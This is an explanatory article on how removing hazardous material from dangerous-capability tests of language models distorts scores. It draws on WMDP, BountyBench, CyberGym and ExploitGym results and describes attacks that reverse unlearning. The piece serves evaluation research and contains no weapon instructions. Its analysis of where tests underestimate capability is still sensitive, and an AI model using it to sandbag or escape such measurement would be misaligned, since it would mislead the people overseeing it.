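# How Truncating, Redacting or Chunking Hazardous Material Affects Tests of Dangerous Capabilities in Language Models

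## Why hazardous material is removed from capability tests, and how removal can mislead

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, and the strongest of them have learned a good deal of biology, chemistry and computer security. Their developers and some governments want to know whether that knowledge could help somebody cause mass harm. Hazardous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do, or help with, things such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results, describes such tests as a key component of AI companies' safety policies.

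A realistic question about making a weapon contains information on how to make one. The people who write these tests therefore often cut, mask, split or replace the most dangerous parts, so the model answers a different question from the one they first wrote. This may raise or lower its score for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. It is hard to tell by how much, because few published studies have run the same hazardous questions with and without the dangerous parts. Much of the evidence comes from experiments on other material and applies to hazardous questions only by analogy.

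### Three forms of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts evaluations of biological risk by method. In a red-team exercise, experts probe the model interactively, as an attacker would. In a controlled study, researchers compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that evaluators can reuse across models. Editing matters most for benchmarks, because a single edit changes the test for every model evaluated. An item is one question or task, along with any text, images, files or answer options that come with it.

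Benchmark items usually take one of three forms, and multiple choice is the simplest to run. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The sample prompt on Inspect Evals' documentation page *WMDP* contains an instruction to reply with one letter in a set format, followed by the question and four options. Test-writers call the three wrong options distractors. Software called the harness sends items to the model, sets length limits, collects answers and calculates the share that are correct. Blind guessing gets about a quarter of them right.

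For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA into open-answer questions that need a short written response. ProtocolQA's questions are about published laboratory protocols with serious errors planted in them. The model reads the faulty protocol and the bad result that followed, then has to propose the fix with no options to choose from. OpenAI considered this version harder and more realistic.

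In an agent task, the model works through many steps with software tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had models write a script for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The model had a command line, a programming environment, web search and a simulator of the robot. A program then checked whether the script ran and moved the right liquids in the right volumes. One reason to run such tests is that agents and biological tools may have capabilities in combination that tests of either one alone would miss, as the Frontier Model Forum warned in a July 2026 brief. But hazardous material can appear in more places in an agent task, in the files and tool output as well as the instructions.

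### Why the test itself can do harm

An information hazard is true information that could help someone do harm if it spread. A good test of dangerous knowledge is almost certain to be one, because it contains questions about what an attacker would need to know, along with expert-checked answers that an attacker could study. Li and colleagues said they did not build WMDP directly out of sensitive information because such a dataset would make malicious actors more capable.

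A publication can also create an attention hazard by pointing people towards a misuse they had not considered, even if it teaches them no method. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* addresses both hazards by sorting information according to who may see it. The public gets general methods, headline results and one sample question, with any hazardous detail, such as the specific virus, redacted. More sensitive methods and datasets go to trusted experts, agencies and other developers. Private test sets stay with the developers, evaluators and national security officials who need them for a decision.

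Test writers edit hazardous items rather than relying on secrecy alone because secrecy has drawbacks. Li and colleagues complained that private evaluations limit outside research into reducing misuse. If outsiders are to run a test, its writers have to make it safe for them to read. Even a private item passes through a harness, a set of logs and perhaps a human grader, and each copy could leak.

Test writers also withhold or reword some items for reasons that have little to do with leaks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, that reused questions are more likely to end up in the training data of new models, which can then score well from memory. A model may also refuse an item that reads like a request for a weapon, so some writers soften the wording to get an answer. Liu and colleagues hid the purpose of one of the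 tasks they gave to models.

### How WMDP keeps the dangerous part out

Li and colleagues began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where a language model might help. For biology, the steps ran from the idea for an attack, through design and construction, to testing and release. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that were closely related to the dangerous knowledge, in one of three ways, but did not contain it.

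A question can cover a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge. A precursor is something a person would have to learn first. For example, research on making existing pathogens more transmissible or virulent is a precursor to developing new viruses. A neighbour is material close to the boundary between harmless and sensitive knowledge. Some topics in chemistry, such as synthesis, range from harmless to very sensitive, and the questions collected on them are near that boundary. A component is one part of something dangerous, such as the payload, trigger or means of infection of a cyberweapon. A question about one of these parts is much less dangerous than instructions for the whole weapon.

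Once the questions were written, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. Domain experts then flagged any question they thought was sensitive, and the team immediately removed it. Because most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, two more experts judged the sensitivity of each question in those fields. Lawyers also reviewed the set against United States export controls. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, still lists 4,157 questions, which is the count from an earlier version.

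Excluding hazardous material left gaps in WMDP. For the release of a pathogen, Li and colleagues relied on questions about historical weapons programmes and terrorism. They added none about potential pandemic agents because they judged the information too sensitive. WMDP therefore covers some steps of an attack better than others, and its coverage is thinnest where the danger is greatest.

Li and colleagues could check whether the screening changed what the test measures because they kept 122 of the rejected biology questions, which were too sensitive to publish, as a private set. They ran two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on these questions. Each model got about the same share right as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, a procedure that tries to strip chosen knowledge out of a model. This is direct evidence that, for these two models, results on the public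 questions track results on the private ones. It is little evidence about the effect of editing, because the two sets contain different questions and Li and colleagues did not test the same question with and without its dangerous words.

They could hardly have done so for most of WMDP, because its public questions are proxy items. These are less dangerous questions used in place of dangerous ones, on the expectation that models that do well on one kind will also do well on the other. An item written as a proxy has no dangerous original, unlike one made by altering a dangerous item.

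### Four edits on one harmless item

The invented item below is about culturing yeast, a safe subject for a demonstration because Li and colleagues use it as their example of knowledge that a model ought to keep.

> Notes: A student boils sugar water and pours it into two flasks. She adds baker's yeast to flask 1 while the water is at 80 °C. She lets flask 2 cool to 30 °C, then adds yeast from the same packet. Both flasks stand at 30 °C overnight. By morning, flask 2 is bubbling and flask 1 is not.
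>
> Question: Why is flask 1 not bubbling?
>
> A. The yeast in the packet was dead.
> B. The water held too little sugar.
> C. The hot water killed the yeast.
> D. The flasks stood in too cold a place overnight.

The answer is C, which a solver can legitimately reach in two ways. One is to know that water at 80 °C kills yeast. The other is to rule out A, B and D because flask 2 worked with the same yeast, the same sugar water and the same night at 30 °C.

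This is the intact version, the item as its writer first wrote it. Now pretend that "80 °C" is a dangerous secret.

Redaction means removing or masking chosen words, passages or images because of their content. An evaluator who redacts the secret changes the second sentence of the notes to read "with the water at [REDACTED]". This removes the number but leaves most of the information, because the student has just boiled the water, flask 2 has to cool, and option C contains the word "hot". To remove the idea too, the evaluator would have to mask all of these clues, which would leave little of the question.

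Real redaction has the same problem. *RedacBench* (2026) tested how well eleven language models could remove sensitive statements from documents, and the best result was 80.9% removed. This is evidence by analogy, since the task was protecting secrets in documents, not preparing a weapons test. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a masked text no longer contains what the mask covers.

Truncation means cutting a text off at a length limit, whatever it says. If the harness passes on only the first 30 words of the notes, the text stops early in the third sentence. The secret, "80 °C", survives because it comes near the start, but the comparison with flask 2, which is harmless and useful evidence, is lost. Truncation therefore fails here as a safety measure. A length limit in the harness can do this to an item without anybody deciding to edit it.

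Chunking means splitting one text into parts that the model receives or processes separately. The evaluator might send the two sentences about boiling and flask 1 in one message, and the rest of the notes in another. This keeps every word but weakens the connection between the parts, because the argument from flask 2 works only if the solver considers both flasks together. If the harness runs the parts in separate sessions and only joins the answers, no single session contains the whole problem.

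Substitution means replacing hazardous material with something harmless that plays the same part in the item. The evaluator could let both flasks cool, have the student stir table salt into flask 1 until no more will dissolve, and change option C to "The salt stopped the yeast". The new item keeps the same structure, with one spoiled flask, one flask for comparison and three distractors that the comparison rules out. It also reads naturally, with no brackets or missing ending. But a solver who knows about heat and nothing about salt can no longer use one of the two ways to reach the answer.

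### Dropped items and censored reports

Dropping questions from a test, unlike editing them, leaves every question the model sees intact, but it can still change the average score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of 279 questions on practical laboratory virology whose writers had already excluded explicitly hazardous material. The evaluators ran the 107 text-only questions and left out the 172 that need images. The text questions may be easier or harder than the image questions, so the report rightly warns against treating its figure as a score on the full benchmark.

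The reason in that case was the images rather than danger, but the arithmetic is the same when an evaluator drops the most hazardous questions. McCaslin and colleagues want anyone who runs only part of a test to publish the size of the full test and the rule for choosing the part.

Sensitive material is also redacted from published reports. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to redact major parts of a sample question if it contains sensitive information, and their own example has a bracketed blank where the pathogen's name would be. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026), which tests how much sensitive biomedical detail chatbots give away, likewise uses placeholders in the public descriptions of its scenarios. In both cases, the redactions keep sensitive details out of the public account. Redacting a report after the test does not affect the score, but editing an item before the model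 receives it may affect the score greatly.

A reader who finds "[REDACTED]" in a developer's report often can't tell which of the two happened. McCaslin and colleagues found that some reports use significantly modified public benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. When details are too sensitive to publish, they recommend that the developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that party's statement.

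### The edit effect

Let A(M, intact) be the share of intact items that model M gets right, and A(M, edited) the share it gets right on the same items after editing. The edit effect is the difference:

E(M) = A(M, edited) − A(M, intact)

If a model gets 65% of the intact items right and 57% of the edited ones, its edit effect is −8 percentage points. A negative effect makes the model look less capable than it is on the original items, and a positive effect makes it look more capable. Because the effect is an average, changes to different items can cancel out. If editing makes ten items in a hundred impossible and ten others easy to guess, the edit effect may be zero even though twenty items are damaged.

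The two runs must differ only in the edit, with the same model, harness, scoring and items. The yeast item allows this comparison under all four edits. The comparison is impossible for a dropped item, which has no edited version, and for a WMDP question that was written as a proxy, which has no intact version.

A difference of a few points matters because evaluators often compare a score with a fixed threshold. In a stylised example by McCaslin and colleagues, a score under 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test is strong evidence for a rule-out, the conclusion that a model lacks the dangerous ability. A score of 60% or more is weak evidence for a rule-in, the firm conclusion that the ability is present, and more testing is needed. The table applies that threshold to three imaginary models.

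| Model | Intact items | Edited items, every model loses 8 points | Edited items, losses differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 72% | 64% | 56% (loses 16) |
| Y | 65% | 57% | 62% (loses 3) |
| Z | 50% | 42% | 42% (loses 8) |

When removal lowers every model's score by 8 points, the ranking stays X, Y, Z, so the test still correctly identifies the strongest model. But Y's score falls from 65% to 57%, which is below the threshold. An evaluator who keeps the same threshold after the test changes will clear Y, even though Y is as capable as before.

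When editing lowers models' scores by different amounts, it can also make their ranking wrong. The gap between two models on the edited items equals their gap on the intact items plus the difference between their edit effects. X led Y by 7 points on the intact items, but its edit effect is 13 points worse, so it trails by 6 on the edited items, and the evaluator clears the most capable model of the three. A ranking reverses only when the difference between the edit effects favors the trailing model and is larger than the original gap.

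Edits may lower some models' scores more than others'. Bean and colleagues note that complex instructions can hurt weaker models disproportionately, though this comes from general benchmarks and applies to hazardous items only by analogy. If edits work the same way, they will widen the gaps between models without changing their ranking. But edits could also hurt stronger models more, because a model that reads the student's notes closely loses information it was using when half of them are removed, while a model that picks the most likely-sounding option wasn't relying on the notes.

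One partial remedy is to measure a new human baseline when the test is edited. When OpenAI converted the ProtocolQA questions to open answers, it also had 19 scientists with doctorates take the converted version. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. Models' scores can therefore be compared with human scores on the same version of the test, rather than on the multiple-choice version. The remedy is only partial because editing a test also affects people's scores, and not necessarily by the same amount as a model's.

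### A confound, or a different test?

If the edit effect is −8 points, the edited test's score could be a distorted measure of the old ability or a sound measure of a new one, depending on what the evaluator claims it shows.

A confound is something that changes along with what the evaluator meant to change and could itself explain the change in score. An evaluator who masks "80 °C" means to change only the amount of dangerous detail in the item, but the mask also removes a fact that helps with the answer and puts an odd bracketed word in the middle of a sentence. If the evaluator then claims that the model cannot troubleshoot the experiment, both side effects are confounds, because either might make a model fail an item it would have solved intact. Bean and colleagues describe the general problem as unmeasured subtasks. In their review, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a specific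 format, which can be difficult in itself, and the score then mixes skill at the format with the skill being tested. Working out what a bracket replaces is also an unmeasured subtask.

If the evaluator claims only that the model cannot explain the failure when the temperature is missing, the edited item tests that claim directly, and the missing temperature is not a confound. But an evaluator judging danger nearly always needs to know how the model does on the intact item, because a person whose experiment has failed knows, or can find out, how hot the water was, and will tell the model.

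The issue here is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. OpenAI's converted questions are a valid test of open-answer troubleshooting, but it would be a mistake to compare the new scores with old multiple-choice scores and attribute the difference to the models.

Substitution is the hardest of the four edits to judge, because a well-made substitute shows no sign of editing. If a model scores differently on the salt item and the heat item, it may simply know more about one than the other, in which case the edited item works properly but tests the wrong knowledge. This matters little for yeast but may matter for weapons, because developers are trying to remove hazardous knowledge from models while keeping related harmless knowledge. In the earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, and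 its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to blind guessing. Its accuracy on a standard set of college biology questions went from 65.3% to 64.6%. An evaluator who had replaced the hazardous biology with college biology would have seen almost no change in the model.

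## When the removed text was needed to do the task

Masking "80 °C" in the yeast item did little harm because the rest of the notes revealed the temperature. Many items lack such clues, so the solver has to recall or infer the missing information before starting on the part the evaluator meant to test.

Suppose a model can solve a share s of the intact items and can recover the missing information in a share r of them. If the two are independent, its score on the redacted items is s × r. A model with s = 90% and r = 20% scores 18%. An evaluator who treats 18% as a measure of skill will conclude that the model can hardly do the task, when it mostly lacks the missing information.

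The edit effect here is −s(1 − r), so at the same r the stronger model loses more points. With r = 20%, a model that solves 90% of the intact items loses 72 points, and one that solves 30% loses 24. The redacted test still ranks them correctly, at 18% and 6%, but both scores are low enough to make the models look harmless.

### Personal data removed from ordinary tests

A privacy experiment shows that performance losses from redaction can vary widely. In *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) used an automatic tool to replace names, places, organisations, dates, times, sensitive numbers and titles of works with tags for the type of thing removed. They ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B on the original and redacted versions of 17 tasks. The material was harmless and the models are now old, so this is evidence by analogy,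 but it includes the paired comparison that tests of hazardous capabilities usually lack.

Redaction changed scores by anywhere from a relative gain of 6.5% to a relative loss of 100%. Claude judged whether film reviews were favourable almost as well without the names (95.5%) as with them (95.8%). Another task involved working out which book each of seven friends had after several swaps. Claude's score on it fell from 100% to 4.8% and GPT-4o's from 99.6% to zero, because the redaction tool had replaced every friend's name with the same tag, which made the swaps impossible to follow.

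The number of items the tool altered was a poor guide to how much the score fell. The tool altered 91% of the items in a task about judging causes, yet Claude's score fell only from 69% to 63%. The drop depended on whether the answer required the removed words. When Pal and colleagues restored the kinds of words a task needed and redacted only the others, Claude regained most of the lost score. On questions about dates, Claude scored 92.8% on the originals, 40.6% with everything redacted and 86.3% with only the names redacted. On the book-swapping task, its score rose back to 93%. Some loss remained on all six retested tasks, including a relative loss of 16.5% on questions about a table of penguins.

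The redacted book-swapping task also ranked the models in the wrong order. Mistral had solved only 22.8% of the intact items, against nearly 100% for Claude and GPT-4o, but it came first on the redacted items with 12.8%. Pal and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o tended to point out that information was missing and give no answer, while Mistral made up values for the tags and carried on. Mistral's score was close to the roughly 14% that blind guessing would get on these seven-option items, so its lead was no sign of ability. The other two scored lower because they correctly declined to guess.

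The models may have done worse because they lacked the removed information or because the tags confused them. Pal and colleagues also trained two small models, BART and GPT-2, which allows a rough check, because training on tagged text should repair a loss caused by unfamiliar tags. BART's accuracy at spotting duplicate questions fell from 90.4% to 83.8% when only the test was redacted, and training on redacted text brought it back to 88.5%, so most of that loss came from unfamiliarity. On a task of finding answers in a passage, BART's score fell from 74.9 to 60.2 when only the test was redacted, and training on redacted text gave 57.7. GPT-2's score on that task fell from 55.8 to 48.7 with or without training on redacted text. For questions of that sort, the loss came from the missing information.

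### Cyberattack tasks that give information in steps

Some security benchmarks let evaluators vary how much they tell the model about the same flaw. Their designers did this to adjust difficulty, and the flaws are public and already fixed. Because these benchmarks still test a hazardous capability, they provide direct evidence of how missing information affects scores, but not of what happens when an evaluator redacts for safety.

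Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent has to produce an input that proves the flaw is there, and a program checks that the input crashes the old version of the software and not the repaired one. There are four levels of information:

- Level 0: the agent gets only the code.
- Level 1, the main setting: it also gets a text description, with details such as the flaw's type, root cause and rough location.
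- Level 2: it also gets a record of where in the code the crash happens.
- Level 3: it also gets the patch, which is the change that fixed the flaw, and the repaired code.

Using the OpenHands agent framework, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0, which omits the description. For level 1, which includes it, the Inspect Evals documentation page *CyberGym* cites the paper's figure of 9.4% for GPT-4.1 with the best-performing framework. If the framework was the same in both cases, removing the description lowered the success rate by 5.9 percentage points, a drop of almost two-thirds.

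Part of that drop comes from the scoring. At level 0 the agent may look for any flaw, but it gets credit only if its input stops working once the target flaw is repaired. Wang and colleagues found that without the description the agent reproduced far fewer of the target flaws but found slightly more flaws that were still present in the repaired versions, which do not count as reproductions. In a separate exercise, they gave agents the code of 431 open-source projects without describing any flaw, and the agents found 25 previously unreported vulnerabilities. Even in 2025, then, agents could find some flaws for themselves, despite the 3.5% score.

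The CyberGym team also treated missing information as a defect in an item. They wrote the descriptions from programmers' notes on each fix and excluded cases where the notes had too little detail about the bug's location and cause. Redacted items need the same check. Some of the team's agents gave up and asked the user for details, such as the expected input format. In an automated test nobody answers, so the run counts as a failure.

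The gap between information levels can be much larger than in CyberGym. The tasks in *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) are based on 40 flaws that organisations had paid people for reporting. Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, with up to three attempts at each task, under four conditions: no information about the flaw, a standard label for its general type, the label plus the title of the original report, or the whole report. The table shows results for the first and last conditions. "Custom" marks agents that Zhang and colleagues built themselves.

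| Agent | No information | Full report | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 62.5 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 52.5 |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 55.0 |
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 35.0 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 37.5 |
| Custom, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 35.0 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 27.5 |

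An evaluator who saw only the first column would call all eight agents nearly harmless and have trouble telling them apart. The custom agent with GPT-4.1 solved no tasks without information, but more than half with the report. The best agent in the first column ranks fourth in the second. This change in ranking is weak evidence, because 12.5% of 40 tasks is five tasks and 5% is two, so a little luck could explain it. The general drop in scores without the report is far too large to be luck.

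The whole difference still can't be attributed to the report, because the two conditions differed in more than the removed text. The agent could succeed without any information by attacking any of the flaws on file for that system, whereas with the report it had to attack one particular flaw. But along with the report, it also received the program that would check its work and any other details it needed, such as the ID of the project it had to delete in one task.

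The eight agents together found flaws worth $9,700 in rewards when given no information, and $18,705 when given only the label. Adding the label, which is only a few words long, nearly doubled the total, although a few large rewards can change such a sum considerably. An evaluator who measured redaction by the number of words removed would have considered removing the label a trivial edit.

Neither benchmark shows which piece of information matters most, because each level adds to the one before. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) could show this, because evaluators can include or withhold each piece separately. In its 898 tasks, drawn from ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel, the agent has to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The information about the flaw consists of an input that triggers it, a description and the patch. But the May 2026 paper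 has results only for the default setting, which withholds the patch, so it does not yet show which piece matters most.

In the default setup, with standard defences off and a two-hour limit, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.1 succeeded on between 4 and 15 each. These figures count only attacks that used the flaw the agent had been told about. Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets in all and GPT-5.5 into 210, often through a different flaw that the agent had found itself. This is indirect evidence that, for agents like these, removing the description of a flaw might lower the official score a lot but the real danger much less.

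### Removing the answer

ExploitGym based some of its Linux kernel tasks on published attacks that came with full explanations. It cut each attack down to the part that triggers the flaw and removed the exploitation details from the description. This does not distort the test, because an agent given those details could have copied the solution.

Removing text distorts a test only when the solver was supposed to start from that text. Removing the answer, by contrast, is necessary for the item to be a test at all. The same hazardous paragraph about a pathogen might be background in one item and the solution in another.

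In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats, so that the second group would never learn the dangerous material. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could answer without help and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

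Each question came in two forms. The closed-book form had the question and options, and the open-book form added the abstract. The filtered models did well on the open-book form, as did the models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering had kept the knowledge out of the models without affecting their ability to use it when it was supplied. This is close to direct evidence about redaction, because the material was near the hazardous threshold and the two forms differed only in the kind of passage that a cautious evaluator might cut.

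O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from the abstract. A good open-book score therefore shows that the model can read an abstract, but not that it can plan an experiment or work out why one failed. The multiple-choice format also makes a good score easier to get, because a model can guess some answers from the options alone. Still, the result shows that we can't infer from a low closed-book score that the model would be no use to somebody who already had the paper.

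Running both forms also helps to separate two reasons for failure. A model that fails the closed-book form but passes the open-book one lacked information, while a model that fails both failed for some other reason. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, and these models resisted answering correctly even when they were given the answer. Such resistance may not be permanent. None of the models still resisted when the researchers trained them further on the hazardous subject and then supplied the abstract.

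### What the attacker already has

One argument for redaction is that withholding information is realistic. Few attackers have a full report on the flaw they hope to use, or a passage that contains the answer to their question, so a test that supplies these may exaggerate the danger. This argument has some merit, since a score of 67.5% with the full report is weak evidence of what an attacker could do without one. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a search tool can find the hazardous text, a person could use the tool directly, and the model would probably add little.

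Security benchmarks differ on whether a realistic test should include the vulnerability's patch, because they model attacks at different times. ExploitGym withholds the patch by default "to simulate realistic exploitation conditions", modeling an attacker who strikes before the patch is released. CyberGym supplies it at level 3, also for realism, because attackers routinely study newly released patches and target people who have not installed them.

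Each level of CyberGym represents an attacker with different information. At level 0, the attacker has the code but doesn't know where the flaw is. At level 1, the attacker has read a public notice, which often describes a flaw without demonstrating it. At level 2, the attacker has the kind of complete report a security team would want. GPT-4.1's scores of 3.5% and 9.4% are therefore both correct, because they measure what the model can do with different information.

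The evaluator wants the model's score on an item that contains everything the imagined attacker already has or could easily get, and nothing more. If redaction removes any of that material, the score will be too low for that attacker. If the item includes anything else, the score will probably be too high. Evaluators can't know which error affects the test until they have decided what the attacker has or could easily get.

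K is usually larger than the redacted item suggests, because an attacker "could easily get" a lot of information. Zhang and colleagues point out that fewer than 1,000 of the standard labels exist, so an attacker who lacked the right one could have an agent try them all. An attacker can also search the web, whereas ExploitGym blocks nearly all outside connections, partly to stop agents from looking up solutions. That rule is sensible for measuring skill, but it makes K smaller than it would be in practice. And a person, unlike a fixed test item, can supply a detail the model asks for, such as the temperature in the yeast item. If the test counts such a request as a failure, the redaction is hard to defend as realistic.

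Scores from tests that include a description of the flaw can also be mistaken for scores at finding flaws. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by a security company, puts Mythos at 83.1% in April 2026, says that several companies now claim more than 90%, and notes that most published results are still for level 1, which includes the description. These scores mean that current models are very good at reproducing a flaw that somebody has already found and described, but they don't measure how well models find one. The gap that GPT-4.1 showed between levels 0 and 1 can't be used to estimate that, because a model that solves 9% of tasks with the description can lose at most 9 points without it, while one that solves 90% might lose anywhere from hardly any points to nearly all 90.

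To measure how much the model adds, the evaluator also has to give the same K to people working without it. People with the abstract would probably do well on O'Brien and colleagues' questions on their own, so a high open-book score would not mean that the model had helped them much. On BountyBench, by contrast, the eight agents still failed between a third and two-thirds of the tasks even with the full report, so having the information was not enough. A model that can do the rest of the work there may be a real help to an attacker who can't do it themselves.

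## When the answer can be guessed from what remains

The product s × r assumes that a model fails every item whose missing information it can't recover. But on a multiple-choice test the model still picks an option, and some of its picks will be right. If it guesses correctly a share g of the time, its score on the redacted items is

sr + (1 − sr)g

The model with s = 90% and r = 20% scored 18% without guessing. It scores 38.5% if it guesses blindly among four options, and 59% if something in the options lets it guess right half the time. A weaker model with s = 30% and the same r scores 53% if it also guesses right half the time. With the same guessing on the intact items, the two models would score 95% and 65%. Redaction shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to 6, and both scores look fairly high even though the models could seldom recover the hazardous information.

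### Answering without the question

A choice-only test measures g by giving the model the answer options without the question. Researchers had earlier trained small models on parts of test items to look for clues to the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) adapted the method to large language models, which need only a prompt with some worked examples. They tested four open models on three general benchmarks, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. Llama 2 got 58.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. People had written the correct continuations and another model had written the wrong ones, so Llama 2 may have picked out the correct ones by their style.

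O'Brien and colleagues tested models on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions by showing them only the answer choices. This is direct evidence about a hazardous-capability benchmark, although the test left the questions out entirely rather than redacting them. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, against 25% by chance. Llama 3.3 had probably not seen the benchmark, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP was released in March 2024. Always choosing the longest option, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46%.

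All three models got the same 405 questions right, or 31.81% of the set. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180. Some questions are therefore much easier to guess than others, and different models tend to guess the same ones.

O'Brien and colleagues then used this split to break down the scores of their own models, which did receive the questions. The table shows scores for the model they trained on unfiltered data and one of the two they trained on filtered data.

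| Model | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Filtered (weaker filter) | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |

How much biology the unfiltered model's score of 52.79% represents depends on how well the model guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with accuracy g, its score is A = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (A − g)/(1 − g). The unfiltered model knows 37% of the answers if g is 25%, but less than 6% if g is 50%. It is much smaller than the three models that took the choice-only test, so its g may well be lower than theirs, but an evaluator who hasn't measured g can't tell which estimate is closer.

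Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues gives a reason to distrust the raw score. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biothreat papers to make them wrong, hoping that a model trained on them would know even less. Training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit patterns in the test.

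### What gives the answer away

Correct answers tend to be long, probably because their writers add qualifications to make them strictly true. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) measured this on a harmless subject. In its first version, the correct option was the single longest in over 55% of questions, against an expected 25%. Lengthening 136 distractors reduced that share to 43.2%. The first version also used "always" 49 times, only in distractors, and "may" 13 times, only in correct answers.

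The remaining bias may help stronger models more, which would affect comparisons between models. In the 2024 experiments, larger models tended to score higher from the options alone. This casts doubt on the geoscience paper's argument that the bias helps all models equally and so should not affect comparisons.

The question can also contain the answer. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a WMDP cybersecurity question that asks what the "max_len" setting does in LibFuzzer, a tool for finding bugs. It sets the maximum length of a test input. Masking the tool's name would remove the question's only specialist term, but "max_len" would still give away the answer.

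That item was among the questions on which a model most readily regained accuracy when researchers used an attack to try to reverse unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions where the attack raised accuracy, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of what looked like recovered knowledge was the model regaining its ability to guess.

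### Is it guessing or inference?

Suppose a model sees only the four options of the yeast item and picks C, "The hot water killed the yeast". It may tend to pick options that sound like explanations, or it may have inferred that the question is about a failed culture and judged heat to be the most likely cause. Researchers disagree about how much of models' success from the options alone comes from such inference, and whether that success should count against a test.

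In 2024, Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for how models pick the right option without seeing the question. To test for memorisation, they kept the question but left the options blank or made all four identical, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models hardly ever beat the baseline. To test for telltale words, they had the models judge each option by itself. On two of the three benchmarks, this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models must have been comparing them. To test whether the models could infer the missing question, they had them write it from the options and then answer it. Among 43 cases in which Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of the questions had the same meaning as the original.

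Newer models seem better at guessing answers without the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 of them, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on a set of school science questions it had not seen. The researchers also analysed 180 passages of written reasoning from three of the models. Some of the reasoning was superficial, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to infer the question. When they inferred a question, it matched the original 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers treat it as soft evidence.

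*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into a rule, under which an item has a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% had shortcuts by this definition.

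If a model can reconstruct and answer a question using general knowledge, a correct answer is weak evidence of dangerous capabilities, but if the inference requires virology, a correct answer is evidence that the model knows virology. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that WMDP contains both kinds of question. Filtering biology out of the training data lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points on the guessable questions and by 9.3 on the rest. This would be strange if the guessable questions rewarded only a preference for long answers. One of them asks what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option is both the longest and the only accurate description of the enzyme's job, so a model could find it by picking the longest option or by knowing the virology.

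### Making guesses less useful

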